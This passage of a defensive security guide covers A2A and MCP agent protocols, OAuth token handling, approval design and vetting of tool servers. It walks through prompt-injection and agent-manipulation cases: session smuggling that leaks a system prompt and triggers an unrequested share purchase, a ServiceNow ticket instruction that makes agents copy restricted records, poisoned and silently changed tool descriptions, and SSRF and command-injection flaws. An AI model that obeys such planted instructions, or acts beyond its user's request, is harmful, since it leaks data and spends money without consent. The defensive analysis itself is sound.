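2. It sends a message with context number c-2217 and no task number. A2A allows this as the normal way to start a new task in an existing conversation.
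3. The remote agent creates the task and answers using the conversation's history, which includes the manufacturer's suppliers and earlier ratings.

The rival can also plant a message in the history stating that Harrow Castings has missed several payments, and the remote agent might use it in the manufacturer's next check. As with an MCP handle, the rival has to obtain the number first.

Lotfi and colleagues attribute the flaw to a difference in how the specification treats tasks and contexts. It requires a remote agent to check who may read or cancel a task, but they found no such rule for contexts. Their reading is debatable, because the specification also requires authorisation checks on every request and extends them to "tasks and other resources", which could include contexts. But its list of operations to restrict covers only tasks, and it lets each agent's developer decide the limits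 of access. A developer who followed that list could easily leave contexts unprotected.

The proposed fix ties each context to the client that created it. The remote agent would refuse other clients unless the owner had agreed to share the context.

### Identity loss across several agents

A2A identifies only the immediate caller. When a clerk asks the payables agent for a risk check, the credit firm's agent receives the payables agent's login, not the clerk's. If the credit firm's agent passes part of the work to a third company's register agent, that agent can identify only the credit firm.

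The attack uses an authorisation request that travels back along this chain. Suppose an attacker controls the credit firm's agent. The register agent pauses its task and asks for access to a paid account. The request passes through the credit firm's agent to the payables agent, which shows it to the clerk. The request does not identify the agent that made it or show how many agents it has passed through, so it appears to the clerk to come from the company's own payables agent. The service that issues the credential has no more information than the clerk.

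If the credential then travels down the chain, the attacker's agent can keep a copy and reuse it. The specification warns of this and recommends sending credentials directly to the agent that requested them, or binding them so that only that agent can use them. Lotfi and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce this recommendation when the protocol never identifies that agent. Direct delivery would prevent the copying, but the clerk could still approve a request from the wrong agent.

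One proposed remedy is a signed record of the original user and every agent in the delegation chain. OAuth token exchange, a standard way of swapping one token for another, could carry this record. Each authorisation request would have to include it, and each credential would work only for one named agent and one service.

### Unattested skills

A client agent often chooses a remote agent by reading the skills on its card. A skill is mostly text: an identifier, a name, a description and some tags. An attacker can publish a card that advertises supplier-risk ratings, accept the manufacturer's task, copy the data in it and return an invented rating. Each message is valid, so A2A reports no error, and the payables agent may approve a payment based on the rating. LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* describes the same abuse of agent cards as a way for an attacker to "win" tasks that should go to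 other agents.

Lotfi and colleagues propose that an independent body sign a statement linking a skill to a specific agent for a limited period. Clients would require this statement before delegating sensitive work, and would take the body's key from their own configuration, never from the agent's card. The statement would show that someone accountable had vouched for the agent, but not how the agent behaves on a given day.

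The researchers also built formal models of these three flaws. Software can search such models exhaustively, within set limits, for rule violations. Each model still allowed the attack with A2A's existing protections in place, and adding the proposed fix prevented it.

### The other eight findings

| Stage | Finding | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Gap in trust for signing keys | A client accepts a key from an address that the card itself supplied |
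| Execution | Stream leakage after revocation | An open stream keeps delivering updates after a client has lost its access |
| Execution | Artifact chunk integrity | A client cannot confirm that a result sent in pieces is complete and unaltered |
| Execution | Concurrent access | A task changes between the permission check and the action |
| Execution | Unverified webhook address | A client directs updates to a public address that belongs to someone else |
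| Interruption | Authorisation scope amplification | A request for access asks for more than the original task needs |
| Interruption | Circular delegation | Agents wait for one another and none can proceed |
| Interruption | No timeout | A paused task stays paused indefinitely |

### Whether to change the protocol or the agents

Lotfi and colleagues reported context injection and identity loss, the two flaws they consider most severe, to A2A's maintainers. The project's Technical Steering Committee, which includes representatives of AWS, Cisco and Google (Microsoft, 2026), has responded. The researchers say they are working with the committee to address the flaws in the specification, but they do not report which changes it has accepted.

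*Safeguarding AI Agents*, a guide Palo Alto Networks prepared with help from a Google team, attributes A2A's risks to how companies implement and use the protocol. This view is workable for context injection, because the credit firm can record who created each context and refuse everyone else without waiting for a new version of A2A. But a company cannot solve identity loss alone, because any record of the clerk's identity that the manufacturer attaches to its request is useless unless every later agent understands it and passes it on. Skill statements also need a shared format and independent bodies willing to issue them.

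A2ABreak examined only the text of the specification, so it gives no estimate of how many deployed agents have these flaws. Some products may already check who owns a context. Others probably have additional weaknesses, because the study assumed that developers switch on every optional safeguard, and in practice they don't.

### Session smuggling

An agent can also steer another with ordinary conversation. In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack it calls agent session smuggling. A financial assistant delegated a request for market news to a research assistant that the researchers had made malicious. Before returning the news, the research assistant sent extra messages in the same session.

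In the first demonstration, these messages looked like requests for clarification. The financial assistant answered them one by one and revealed its system instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second, the research assistant presented its instructions as additional requirements for the job, and the financial assistant bought 10 shares the user had not asked for. This version assumed the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had. Both times the user received the expected news summary, and an ordinary chat window would not have shown the rest.

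Unit 42 states that the attack does not reveal a vulnerability in A2A itself. The financial assistant trusted a partner it had chosen to work with, and the same could happen under any protocol that lets agents converse. Unit 42 considers MCP less exposed because MCP servers usually handle isolated calls and do not run models. However, an MCP server can run a model and ask questions in the middle of a call, so the difference is only in how the protocols are commonly used. The two demonstrations show that the attack is possible but give no success rate, and Unit 42 had not seen real attackers use it.

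Unit 42's main defence is to have a person confirm sensitive actions through a channel the model cannot influence. The host can also compare each incoming message with the original request and end the session if the subject changes. This check would probably catch a share purchase during a news request more easily than it would catch a clarifying question about the user's portfolio. Signed cards would help against an impostor, but not against a known partner that had turned malicious.

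### The Now Assist case

Systems in which one administrator controls all the agents can still be vulnerable, though Unit 42 expected them to carry less risk. AppOmni, which sells security software for business applications, showed this by testing Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow's platform for managing IT requests and other business records. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, ran the tests. Now Assist agents find one another through ServiceNow's own software, so the case is not evidence of a flaw in A2A.

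Costello used an account that could create tickets but not read other people's. He created a ticket and, in its description, instructed any agent reading it to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into his, with help from other agents if necessary. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the new ticket. That agent could not edit records, so it recruited one that could. The second agent ran with the administrator's permissions and copied the restricted text into Costello's ticket, where he could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, the agents gave a user administrator rights and sent record contents out by email.

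Three default settings made this possible. The available models supported agent discovery, the platform put agents deployed to the same channel into one team, and it marked each newly published agent as discoverable. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. Costello agreed that it was not a bug in the AI, but told The Hacker News (*ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked*, 2025) that this made the discovery alarming, because a company could be exposed without changing any settings.

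AppOmni recommends that a person approve each action by a tool that can change records or send email. It also advises companies to group agents into small teams, each containing only the agents needed for one job. In Costello's test, the categorising agent could not then have recruited an agent that edits records.

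## Granting access: identity, tokens and human approval

A company can limit the kind of damage AppOmni caused in Now Assist by making five decisions about each agent before connecting it to anything:

1. Give the agent its own account. If the payables agent logs in as an employee, the finance system's log cannot separate the agent's payments from the employee's. Staff also cannot disable the agent without locking the employee out.
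2. Decide whether the agent acts as itself or for a user. An agent that matches invoices overnight has no user present and needs rights of its own. An agent that works on a clerk's request should act for the clerk and reach nothing the clerk cannot reach.
3. Grant the narrowest permission that lets the agent do the job.
4. Set an expiry, so that a stolen credential soon stops working.
5. List the actions that need a person's approval.

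At the pump manufacturer, the result might look like this:

| Action | Acts as | Permission | Token expires after | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a purchase order | Itself | orders:read | 15 minutes | None |
| Request a supplier-risk rating | Itself | ratings:request | 15 minutes | None |
| Create a payment up to $5,000 | The clerk | payments:create | 5 minutes | None if the order matches |
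| Create a payment above $5,000 | The clerk | payments:create | 5 minutes | A manager |
| Change a supplier's bank account | Nobody | None | Not applicable | Staff do this themselves |

Both payment rows use the same permission because a token that allows payments usually doesn't specify an amount, so the finance server's own code has to enforce the $5,000 limit. The payment tool should also take a supplier number instead of an account number, so that the finance system pays the account already on file whatever the invoice contains.

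### How an MCP client gets a token

MCP uses OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without handing over a password. An authorization server logs the user in and issues tokens, and the MCP server accepts or refuses them. OAuth calls each permission a scope. When the clerk first connects the payables host to the finance server, the exchange in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) runs as follows:

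1. The client sends a request without a token. The finance server refuses it with status 401 and points to a metadata document. It should also name the scopes the request needs.
2. The client reads the document to find out which authorization servers the finance server trusts. It picks one and fetches that server's metadata, which includes an identifier called the issuer. The client records the issuer.
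3. The client settles on a client ID, which identifies the application to the authorization server.
4. The client generates a random secret and opens the clerk's browser at the authorization server. The request carries a hash of the secret (a fingerprint that does not reveal it), the scopes, and the finance server's address in a field named "resource".
5. The clerk logs in and approves. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code and, if it follows the recommendation, its issuer.
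6. The client checks the issuer, then exchanges the code, the secret and the resource address for an access token.
7. The client repeats its original request with the token, and includes the token in every later request.

PKCE uses the secret and its hash to stop someone who intercepts the one-time code from redeeming it without the secret. A client must refuse to continue if the authorization server's metadata does not list PKCE support.

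The client fetches several addresses during this exchange, and a malicious MCP server can supply addresses inside the company's network, causing the company's own host to send requests to them. This attack is called server-side request forgery. Model Context Protocol recommends that hosts running on servers block private addresses and apply the same check to every redirect.

Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server can run without any login. A local stdio server takes its credentials from its environment, often as a long-lived key on an employee's laptop.

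### Adding permissions and renewing tokens

If the agent holds only orders:read and calls the payment tool, the finance server should return status 403 and name the missing scope. A client working for a user should then request a new token, which is called step-up authorization. The request should include the missing scope and all the scopes the client requested before, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. The agent's access therefore grows during the day. An agent that needed payments:create for one invoice at 9 a.m. may still hold it at 5 p.m., unless the company issues payment tokens separately and lets them expire.

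A server's author can also cause excessive access without noticing. If the server's first refusal doesn't specify any scopes, the client requests every scope listed in the server's metadata. That list should therefore contain only the scopes that basic use requires.

A long job, such as a month-end reconciliation, may still be running when its access token expires. A refresh token lets the client obtain new access tokens without asking the user again, but anyone who steals it gets more than a few minutes of access. For clients that cannot store a secret securely, such as desktop programs, the authorization server must replace the refresh token each time it is used.

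### Why a token must work at one server only

Suppose the finance server and the outside currency converter trust the same authorization server. The host sends the converter a valid token that identifies the clerk. If the finance server accepts any valid token from that authorization server, the converter's operator can send the clerk's token to the finance server and read purchase orders.

The "resource" field prevents this. The authorization server writes the intended recipient, called the audience, into the token, and the finance server must reject any token issued for another server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that this binding works only if the authorization server supports it and the MCP server checks the audience. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, calls this kind of confusion the most common exploit in production,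 though the article gives no counts.

A related mistake is to pass a user's token onward. If the finance server needs to query the bank, MCP forbids it to forward the clerk's token, so it has to obtain its own from the bank's authorization server. If it forwarded the clerk's token, the bank's log could attribute the request to the wrong party. A token that works at both places also lets someone who breaks into one reach the other.

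An MCP server that acts as a go-between can also give an attacker access the user never approved. Suppose the manufacturer runs one in front of an outside document store:

1. The store recognises the go-between by a single fixed client ID. The clerk approves it once, and the store leaves a cookie in the clerk's browser to remember the approval.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the go-between, gives an address the attacker controls for the reply, and sends the clerk a link.
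3. The clerk clicks. The store finds the cookie and skips its approval screen, and the go-between sends an authorization code to the attacker's address.
4. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and reads the store's documents as the clerk.

This is another confused deputy problem, with the go-between as the deputy. To prevent it, the go-between must ask the clerk to approve each client separately before contacting the store. The approval page must show the client's name, the scopes and the address that will receive the reply.

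### What issuer validation prevents

One MCP client may deal with many authorization servers, and an attacker may run one of them. In a mix-up attack, the attacker tricks the client into treating an authorization code from an honest server as if it came from the attacker's server. The client then sends the code to the attacker's server when it tries to redeem it. PKCE does not prevent this, because the client sends its PKCE secret, the code verifier, along with the code.

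The issuer check stops the client before it sends anything. The client compares the issuer in the reply, character for character, with the one it recorded before opening the browser, and abandons the login if they differ. It must also reject a reply without an issuer if the server's metadata states that the server sends one. Without that statement, the client may accept a reply that has no issuer, so an older authorization server can still leave the client exposed. Authorization servers don't yet have to send the issuer, but a later revision of Model Context Protocol is expected to require it.

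### Client metadata documents

An authorization server must identify the client application requesting access. Under Dynamic Client Registration, the client sends the server a description of itself and receives a new ID. The server must store a record for every client that registers, and often cannot determine who registered it.

Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, proposed using a web address as the ID. The address leads to a short JSON document:

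```
{
  "client_id": "https://payables.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Payables Host",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://payables.example/callback"]
}
```

The authorization server fetches the document, checks that the client_id matches the address exactly, and sends codes only to a listed redirect address. An attacker can copy the name "Payables Host" but cannot publish a document at payables.example without controlling that domain. The same ID works at every authorization server that supports the method.

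The protection is weaker for desktop programs, which receive their codes at an address on the user's own machine. Any program on that machine could be listening at that address, so the authorization server must show the user the redirect hostname and should add a warning. The server must also guard against server-side request forgery, because it fetches an address that a stranger supplied.

The manufacturer doesn't need either method for its own finance server. An administrator can register the payables host by hand to get a client ID, and Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) tells clients to prefer a preregistered ID when they have one.

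### How the rules changed

Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, traces the changes through the protocol's revisions:

| Revision | Change to authorization |
|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | No authorization rules; each developer decides |
| 2025-03-26 | Adds a framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| 2025-06-18 | Separates MCP servers from authorization servers and requires clients to name the server a token is for |
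| 2025-11-25 | Recommends client metadata documents |
| 2026-07-28 | Requires clients to check any issuer they receive, ties stored client credentials to the authorization server that issued them, and deprecates dynamic registration |

A server built in early 2025 may work normally and still accept tokens meant for other servers. When the manufacturer inherits an old server, it can test for this by sending a valid token issued for a different server. The old server should reject the token with status 401.

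### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

In the standard flow, each employee must approve each server. With 200 employees and 10 servers, a company has up to 2,000 separate approvals and no central list of them. An employee can also connect a personal account to a work tool. The Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension, which became stable in June 2026, moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the service that already handles employee logins.

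Under Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, the clerk logs in to the host through the identity provider, and the host receives proof of the login. The host asks the identity provider to exchange that proof for a signed grant for one MCP server's authorization server. The identity provider checks the clerk's group and role, and issues the grant only if company policy allows it. The host then exchanges the grant for an ordinary access token, and the clerk never sees a separate approval screen.

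Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Visual Studio Code and Anthropic's Claude products support it as clients, and Asana, Atlassian and Figma are among the first servers, according to Model Context Protocol. The grant format is still a draft standard.

Revoking an employee's access at the identity provider blocks new tokens immediately, but a token already issued can keep working, even though the project says revocation takes effect immediately across all clients. The draft standard, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), gives an example access token that lasts 86,400 seconds, or 24 hours. SlashID's *Breaking MCP at the Identity Layer* points out that a clerk dismissed at 14:05 could then use a token issued at 14:02 until the next day. Each MCP server's authorization server sets its own token lifetime, so the manufacturer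 should ask every supplier of an MCP server for that number, since it determines how long a dismissed employee's agent keeps its access.

SlashID, which sells identity-monitoring software, notes that the identity provider records when it grants access but not what the agent does afterwards. The extension also has no effect on a local server that a developer set up with a personal key.

### Passing authority along a delegation chain

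OAuth token exchange can prevent the identity loss that A2ABreak found in A2A. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how an agent gives an authorization server the token it holds and receives a new one for the next recipient.

In the supplier-risk check, the clerk's request passes from the payables agent to the credit firm's risk agent and then to a third company's register agent. For simplicity, we assume all three companies trust one authorization server.

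1. The payables agent sends the authorization server the clerk's token and a token that identifies itself. It receives a token that works only at the risk agent, names the clerk as the user and names the payables agent as the one acting.
2. The risk agent sends in that token with one of its own, and asks for permission to read company filings. It receives a token that works only at the register agent.

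The second token contains:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://register.example",    // works only here
  "sub": "clerk-17",                    // the original user
  "scope": "filings:read",
  "exp": 1796464800,                    // expiry time
  "act": {
    "sub": "risk-agent",                // acting now
    "act": { "sub": "payables-agent" }  // acted earlier
  }
}
```

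If the risk agent had sent only the clerk's token and not its own, the new token could have named only the clerk. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the register agent could not tell the risk agent from the clerk. A company that wants usable logs should require a token that names both the clerk and the risk agent.

Under the standard, recipients should base access decisions only on the main fields and the current actor, and treat the list of earlier actors as information. An investigator can use the list to trace a bad request, but a register agent that follows the standard will not refuse a request because a suspicious agent appeared two steps back. Cancelling the clerk's original token does not automatically cancel the tokens derived from it, so each one should expire quickly.

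The arrangement is harder to build across companies. A grant under Enterprise-Managed Authorization names exactly one authorization server and does not extend to the next agent's partners. McGuinness (2026), in the draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing standards lack a consistent way to represent agents acting for users, and proposes one. SMCP and InterSAGE are also proposals for more secure agent protocols, and a company cannot assume its partners' agents will support either.

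A token obtained through token exchange can still be stolen and used, since it is normally a bearer token. A sender-constrained token is tied to a private key, and the caller must prove with each request that it holds the key. If the register agent's operator copied the risk agent's token from a log, the copy would be useless without the risk agent's key. This protection does not help when a hidden instruction misleads the risk agent, because the agent then uses its own key to make the harmful request.

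### When access controls fail

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 MCP services reachable from the public internet on 28 April 2026. Of these, 11,379 listed at least one tool to a scanner that had not logged in. The listed tools offered database access on 1,056 services and control of the underlying system on 687. Around 90 tools had names such as run_command or shell_exec. Nine services appeared to process payments.

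Censys never called a tool, so the count does not show how many would have worked. Some of the services may have been tests, some may have asked for a login only when a tool ran, and one that appeared to offer a company's production passwords was probably a decoy. The total passed 21,000 by 6 May, but Censys had begun scanning only on 24 April, and much of the rise may be servers that already existed. Earlier scans found fewer servers. Knostic found 1,862 exposed, and all 119 that its researchers checked by hand listed their tools without a login. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reports that Bitsight found roughly 1,000 without authorization. The three companies searched in different ways, so their figures don't give a growth rate. They do show that thousands of operators left a tool list open to strangers. The manufacturer can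 check whether it has done the same by scanning its own addresses from outside.

A server must restrict every query to the caller's own organisation as well as checking the token, because a valid login does not guarantee that customers see only their own data. In June 2025, Asana took its MCP server offline after finding a bug that could have exposed one customer's data to another customer's users, who had valid accounts.

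The ServiceNow vulnerability CVE-2025-12420 let an attacker without a login impersonate a user whose email address they knew, then direct AI agents with that user's rights. The software failed to establish who the caller was because it relied on a secret shared by many customers and linked outside accounts to users by email. Under Enterprise-Managed Authorization, servers may also fall back on email to match existing accounts, but only after checking a grant signed by the identity provider. Servers should use the provider's permanent user identifier wherever they can, because a company may reassign an email address.

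The people who build agents also need limits on their access. According to a July 2026 finding about a Google agent platform, a single edit permission could be enough to compromise the other agents in the same project. The manufacturer should keep the payables agent in its own project and treat anyone who can edit the agent as someone who can make payments.

### What an approval prompt should show

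OAuth records the clerk's consent once, when the host connects. Dissanayaka observes that the agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later, in ways the clerk never pictured. For actions such as large payments, the company needs approval at the time of the action.

A prompt reading "Allow create_payment?" tells the manager almost nothing. A useful one for the castings invoice would show:

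- the supplier, Harrow Castings, and the amount, $48,200;
- the destination account, and whether it has changed since the last payment;
- purchase order 7731, with its total and any difference from the invoice;
- the clerk who started the job; and
- when the payment leaves, and until when staff can cancel it.

The host or the finance system should take these details from the request and the company's records rather than from a summary written by the model, because an instruction hidden in the invoice could change both the summary and the payment. The approval should cover those exact details, so that any change to the amount or account requires a new approval.

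### Approval fatigue and "always allow"

People who receive too many prompts start approving them without reading. Suppose the manufacturer handles 300 invoices a day and a manager spends 40 seconds on each. That takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, nearly all of it spent on correct payments. If the company requires approval only for invoices over $5,000, and there are 25 of those a day, the manager can spend eight minutes on each in the same time. However, a fraudster who learns of the limit will send invoices for $4,900. The company can therefore also require approval for new suppliers, recently changed accounts, and suppliers whose payments pass a weekly total.

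Many hosts offer an "always allow" button that stops the approval prompts for a tool. OX Security, a security company, tested this setting, and Anthropic replied that the behaviour OX reported is documented. Even if the software works as designed, a clerk may not understand the choice. Someone who clicks "always allow" on a $310 payment may be thinking of that payment, while the setting can cover every later call to the tool, whatever the amount.

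The manufacturer can avoid depending on the clerk's choice by moving the approval from the host to the finance system. The agent's tool would create only a proposed payment, and the finance system would release it after a manager approves it under their own login. The agent has no access to that login, so neither a hidden instruction nor an "always allow" setting can complete a payment above the limit.

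## Vetting tool servers: vulnerable code, malicious packages and changed descriptions

Requiring a manager to approve large payments limits what a misled agent can spend, but it doesn't stop a bad MCP server from copying data or taking over the machine it runs on. A company therefore has to decide which servers its agents may use, checking both for coding mistakes that outsiders can exploit and for authors who mean harm.

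### An admission procedure

Suppose the pump manufacturer is considering the outside currency converter. It could put the converter through six steps before any agent connects to it:

| Step | What the manufacturer does | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the publisher | Gets the server's address or package name from the publisher's own website | Impostors with similar names, and addresses that have changed hands |
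| Review code and dependencies | Reads the code of every tool and looks up known flaws in the packages it uses | Exploitable mistakes and planted back doors |
| Pin the version and tool descriptions | Records the exact version and a hash of each tool's entry, and blocks anything different | Malicious updates and descriptions that change after approval |
| Run it in isolation | Gives it no access to company files and lets it contact only listed addresses | Flaws and back doors that the review missed |
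| Enter it in an internal registry | Records its owner, version and tools, and lets hosts connect only to listed servers | Servers that staff or agents add themselves, and clashing tool names |
| Review every change | Repeats the first three steps before accepting a new version | A trusted server that turns malicious or changes owner |

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), recommends a strict code audit, isolation, a filtering proxy for outgoing traffic, and an inventory of every server with its version and patch history. It also warns that an approved server can often gain new capabilities without anyone's consent. Pinning and change reviews are meant to prevent this.

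The manufacturer can complete all six steps only if it runs the converter itself. If the publisher runs it, the manufacturer cannot inspect the code or prevent an update, but it can still check the publisher, pin the descriptions and limit what its agents send. The NSA advises companies to prefer a server they run locally for private data.

### Publishers and registries

A listing in a public registry is weak evidence that a server is safe. OX Security, which sells security products, reports in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* that nine of 11 registries accepted a harmless test server it submitted. GitHub's managed registry blocked the server, according to the company's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*.

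A poorly secured registry can also endanger legitimate servers. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) reports that the registry mcp.so could leak server owners' access tokens, which would let an attacker insert malicious content into servers that people already trusted.

OX Security later analysed 15,465 entries from three registries, including the official one. Muncaster (2026), in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, reports that nearly 16% of the 5,095 distinct hostnames OX examined, or about 800, led to machines outside the United States, some of them in Russia and China. MCP has no field for a server's region, so a company with rules about where its data may go has to check the location itself. A foreign address is not a sign of malice, since a German company, for example, may well host its server in Germany.

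The lapsed hostnames are more worrying. More than 2% of hostnames (at least 100) no longer pointed to a server, and some of their domains were available to buy. A buyer could obtain a valid security certificate for the domain, and any host that still had the old address would send its requests to the buyer's server, possibly with tokens. The manufacturer should regularly check that every hostname in its own registry still belongs to the publisher it approved.

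### Server-side request forgery

Five organisations recently fixed the same kind of mistake in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Each server took an address, or part of one, from an agent and sent a request without checking where it would end up. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported all five cases, according to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026).

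The Google flaw, catalogued publicly as CVE-2026-14540, was in MCP Toolbox for Databases. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an attacker, or an instruction in data the agent reads, supplies a specially written path that makes the approved system reply with a redirect. The toolbox then follows the redirect to an internal address. Google's fix added lists of allowed and blocked addresses.

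Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10 for severity under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-14540* gives it 6.1 under version 3. A company that sets its patching deadlines by severity score should therefore note which version each score uses.

A second flaw in the same toolbox could leak either the user's access token or the broader token of the account the toolbox ran under, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026). The broader token could expose other Google Cloud services to an attacker.

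An open-source documentation search server at JPMorgan had two tools that fetched pages. One checked the domain against a list of allowed ones, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched an address supplied by the caller, so a review of the original would not have found the flaw. Reviewers need to examine every tool in the version the company will run.

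Weaviate's fix restricted one module to Google's own hosts. DINUM's server, which gives agents access to France's open-data platform, had also fetched addresses supplied from outside. According to Stanciuc, Mohiuddin also has unresolved reports about five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims.

### How to check an address

Checking a URL's text against a list of forbidden addresses is not enough, because an attacker can use a harmless-looking hostname that resolves to one of them. Checking the address the hostname resolves to can also fail, because DNS rebinding can point the name to an internal address before the server connects.

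Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, a draft by the same researcher, sets out a better check. Suppose a supplier sends the manufacturer a link to an invoice, and a tool has to fetch it:

1. The tool looks up the numerical network addresses behind the hostname.
2. It refuses the request if any of them is private, belongs to the tool's own machine, or falls in the range that cloud providers use to hand out credentials.
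3. It connects to the address it has just checked, without looking up the name again.
4. If the reply is a redirect, the tool stops, or repeats the whole check on the new address.

The draft also recommends limiting the server's outgoing connections through the operating system or container. If a programmer forgets the check in one tool, as happened at JPMorgan, these limits can still block the request.

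### Commands and database queries

Command injection lets an attacker turn ordinary input into a command that the computer runs. One example, CVE-2025-6514, was in mcp-remote, an adapter that lets hosts built for local servers connect to remote ones. A malicious server could reply with a login address that contained a command, and the adapter would pass it to the operating system. The user only had to connect. The flaw scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity, and people had downloaded the adapter nearly half a million times, according to the security company CloudSEK.

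CVE-2025-49596 affected MCP Inspector, a tool for testing servers during development. It accepted messages without verifying them, so an attacker could send one that ran code on the developer's machine. The developers fixed this in version 0.14.1. A company that reviews only servers would have missed both flaws, so its inventory should also include adapters and test tools.

Tool servers for databases can have a similar problem when they build queries from text the agent supplies. Akamai found an SQL injection flaw in the MCP server for the Apache Doris database that let crafted input change the query. It also found vulnerabilities in the servers for Apache Pinot and Alibaba's database service, and the Pinot flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0. The usual defence against SQL injection is to keep the query fixed and send the agent's values separately, so the database never treats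 them as part of the command.

Estimates of how common such flaws are vary with the method. CloudSEK reports that BlueRock Security analysed more than 7,000 servers and found 36.7% vulnerable to SSRF. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent reviewed the code of 19,000 servers and reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent removed obvious errors, leaving just over 15,000. A third agent, running a different model, checked a random 2,287 of these and accepted only 438, or 19%. The third agent may have dismissed some real flaws, but the manufacturer should still confirm an AI reviewer's findings before rejecting a server because of them.

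### The dispute over local servers

To start a local stdio server, a host passes a command and its arguments to an MCP development kit, which runs the command. The kit then tries to exchange messages with the program this starts. If the program isn't an MCP server, the kit reports an error, but the command has already run.

In April 2026, OX Security called this a systemic vulnerability in Anthropic's official kits. The danger arises when an outsider can influence the command, and OX Security found several products where this was possible:

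- LangFlow, an open-source AI framework owned by IBM, gave anyone a session token that let them add a local server. OX Security found more than 915 copies on the public internet.
- Letta, a platform for building agents, offered only remote servers on its settings page. Its back end also accepted local ones if a logged-in user altered the request.
- Flowise, another AI application builder, permitted only certain commands. The researchers got past this restriction with an option that made a permitted command run a forbidden one.
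- Windsurf, a code editor, let its agent change the configuration file. A malicious website could make the agent add a server, and the editor would start it without asking the user.

Anthropic declined to change the design. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by the developer of a competing agent gateway, quotes Anthropic as calling the design "a secure default" in its reply to OX Security. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that the only word Anthropic has put on record is "expected".

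The case for the design is that stdio exists to start programs, and anyone who can edit the configuration file already has permission to run them. The Model Context Protocol security policy also says that a malicious local server can run any code because the user has started it. LangChain and FastMCP, which make widely used development tools, told OX Security that the behaviour was intended or that application developers should check their inputs.

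OX Security argues that thousands of developers will not all get these checks right, whereas a change in the kits would protect everyone at once. It proposed that the kits run only commands listed in a fixed manifest, block risky programs by default, and require developers to switch on a clearly labelled "dangerous mode" before using commands from outside. Anthropic instead updated its security guidance to advise caution with stdio adapters.

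Anthropic is right that a kit cannot distinguish an administrator's command from an attacker's. But in the OX Security cases, developers let outsiders supply commands, and a required warning flag would make that mistake easier to notice. A list of permitted programs would help less, since the researchers had already bypassed one at Flowise. A manifest would protect better if it fixed the arguments as well as the program.

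OX Security extrapolated its figure of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances from 7,374 public servers it counted using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. A stdio server has no network address of its own, so a scan can find only applications that might start one. How many of these applications are exploitable depends on whether outsiders can reach their settings. The widely quoted figure of 150 million downloads is an even weaker measure of exposed machines. It is roughly the sum of 73 million for the Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, and installing LiteLLM or FastMCP can also download the kit, so one installation can be counted more than once.

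Without waiting for the two sides to agree, the manufacturer can store the complete start command in a file that neither employees nor agents can change, and run the server in a sandbox.

### Tool poisoning

A server with no coding mistakes can still be dangerous if its author poisons a tool description with malicious instructions. Suppose the currency converter's description contains an instruction to look up the supplier's bank details first and include them as a "reference" in each conversion. If the model follows it, it calls the finance server with the company's own valid token, so the request looks normal, and then sends the details to the converter.

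*Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* distinguishes two effects of a tool's description. It can directly prompt the model to take an extra action, such as collecting private data, or it can change how the model uses legitimate tools from other servers on the same host. A harmless-looking converter therefore needs careful review if it shares a host with the finance server.

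Reviewers should read the complete tool entry as the server sends it, since a host may show users only a short summary. They should look for references to other tools, requests for unrelated data, and instructions for the model to keep something from the user. They should check tool annotations and argument names and descriptions just as closely.

The manufacturer can also write its own description of the converter and have its gateway give the model that description instead of the publisher's. It would be even simpler to have ordinary code convert the currency before the model runs, because a fixed calculation doesn't need an agent to choose it.

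### Descriptions that change after approval

A description that was safe at approval may not stay safe. Invariant Labs, a security research company, demonstrated this using an MCP server for the messaging service WhatsApp. The NSA describes the attack:

1. The user connects a host to the honest WhatsApp server and to a second server that the researchers control.
2. The second server shows a harmless description during installation.
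3. After its second use, it switches to a description containing malicious instructions.
4. The model follows them and exposes the user's WhatsApp messages, without notice or approval.

WhatsApp's encryption would not have helped, because the agent had legitimate access to the messages. A malicious server can also ignore MCP's rule that earlier calls must not change the tool list.

To catch the switch, the company can compute a hash of each approved tool entry and keep it in the internal registry. The converter's record might look like this:

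```
{
  "server": "currency-converter",
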